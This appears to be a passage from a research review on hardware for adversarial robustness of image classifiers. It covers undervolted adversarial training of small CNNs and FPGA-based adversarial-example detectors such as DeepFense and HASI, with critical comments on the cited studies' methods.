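The experiments used three small CNNs (LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3), trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Each network trained once at the normal 1.031 volts and once at the lowest voltage at which training reliably finished. In the low-voltage runs with adversarial training, the card also generated the PGD examples at the reduced voltage.

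| Network | Reduced voltage | Power saving |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.806 V | 38.8% |
| VGG-6 | 0.837 V | 33.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.806 V | 38.8% |

A chip's switching power is proportional to the square of its voltage. By that rule alone, the two reduced voltages would save 38.9% and 34.1%, almost exactly the reported figures. The paper does not describe how power was measured, so the reported savings may have been calculated rather than measured. If so, the whole card would save less, because its memory and fans also use power.

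The networks trained at reduced voltage were more accurate under PGD in every comparison, and the difference was larger at higher budgets. It was smallest for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three. Omidi and colleagues, who report these results as curves, suggest that small random errors during training act as regularisation, as deliberately added noise can.

The trained networks ran at normal voltage during the tests, so random errors could not hide their gradients. However, the study used only PGD, and training can still produce a network on which PGD does poorly and another attack does well. AutoAttack, which would have added a margin loss and the gradient-free Square Attack, could have shown whether the gain in robustness was real.

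The gain could also be due to chance. Tiny arithmetic errors during training change the final weights, much as a new random seed does, and robust accuracy varies somewhat between seeds. The paper mentions no repeated runs. Chance is less likely because the gain appeared in every comparison, but several runs of each network would test this better.

The study shows that slightly faulty attack steps can be good enough for adversarial training, at least for these networks. The errors were far smaller than those of an analog crossbar, so we can infer little about A3 from this result. Undervolting reduces power for both the weight updates and the attack steps, so the savings are not capped as they are for an attack-only chip.

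An attacker could also cause such errors on purpose, which is called fault injection. A clock glitch, for instance, shortens a clock cycle so that a circuit stores a result before the calculation has finished. Fault injection differs from an adversarial example because it alters the computation and leaves the image unchanged.

### Hardware that runs defences

Some researchers have built hardware to detect adversarial examples while a network is in use. They often use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. This lets them test a specialised design without paying to have a custom chip made.

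In *DeepFense*, Darvish Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues (2017) ran several detectors on two physical FPGAs. Most of the detectors are copies of the protected network, retrained so that the features of each class lie close to a central point. They flag an image if its features are too far from the centre of its predicted class. Another detector tries to rebuild the image from small patches typical of the predicted class, and flags it if the result is poor.

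The larger FPGA ran eight detectors on 1,400 house-number images a second, while the processor on a small embedded board could run only one at that speed. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues report that the two FPGAs processed 2.74 and 41.5 times as many images per watt as a small NVIDIA GPU board. These ratios are less certain than the speeds because they rely on the design software's estimate of the FPGAs' power.

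More detectors caught more attacks but also rejected more ordinary images. On MNIST, against a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack adapted to the detectors, 16 detectors stopped 84% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 27.6% of clean digits. A more lenient setting reduced false alarms to 8.4% but stopped only 66% of attacks. Rejecting a quarter of clean images would be too many for a car reading road signs, so faster detectors alone do not make this defence practical.

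*HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) used noise to detect attacks. The system classifies an image once normally and again with some of the network's weights randomly left out, leaving out more weights when the first answer is more confident. It adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "cat" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the total is 0.6. A high total suggests an adversarial example. If the total is borderline, the system runs another noisy pass.

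On ImageNet, HASI detected an average of 86% of adversarial examples for VGG16 and 88% for ResNet50, and wrongly flagged 6% of clean images. On a GPU, it took 6 to 20 times as long as an unprotected network. Samavatian and colleagues designed an FPGA accelerator that skips the omitted weights, which cut this to 1.99 times for VGG16 and 1.6 times for ResNet50.

They also tested attacks designed to keep the two sets of probabilities similar. The strongest reduced the detection rate to 81% for VGG16 and 39% for ResNet50. It needed perturbations with an average L2 length of 42 to 47, compared with 1.4 to 10 for the weaker versions, so the changes were probably easy to see. Tramèr and colleagues had evaded a related noise detector by imitating the scores of a real image from another class. A similar attack would be a useful test of HASI, because faster hardware does not show whether the defence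 would withstand it.

An FPGA can also run a network that already has a defence built in. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) did this in *FPGA Adaptive Neural Network Quantization for Adversarial Image Attack Defense*, using a traffic-sign network that stored numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Lower precision made this network less robust. Its average accuracy under three white-box attacks was 55%, compared with 73% for the full-precision version. By contrast, the simulated 4-bit chip of Lammie and colleagues was more robust than software. Adversarial training raised the compact traffic-sign network's accuracy by 15 percentage points under white-box attacks and by 2.5 points on clean images.

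Lu and colleagues used their FPGA only for the forward pass. To generate attacks as well, the FPGA would need circuits that carry the error back to the image. The speeds reported for HASI and DeepFense are for detecting adversarial examples, so they don't measure how quickly or efficiently an FPGA could generate them.
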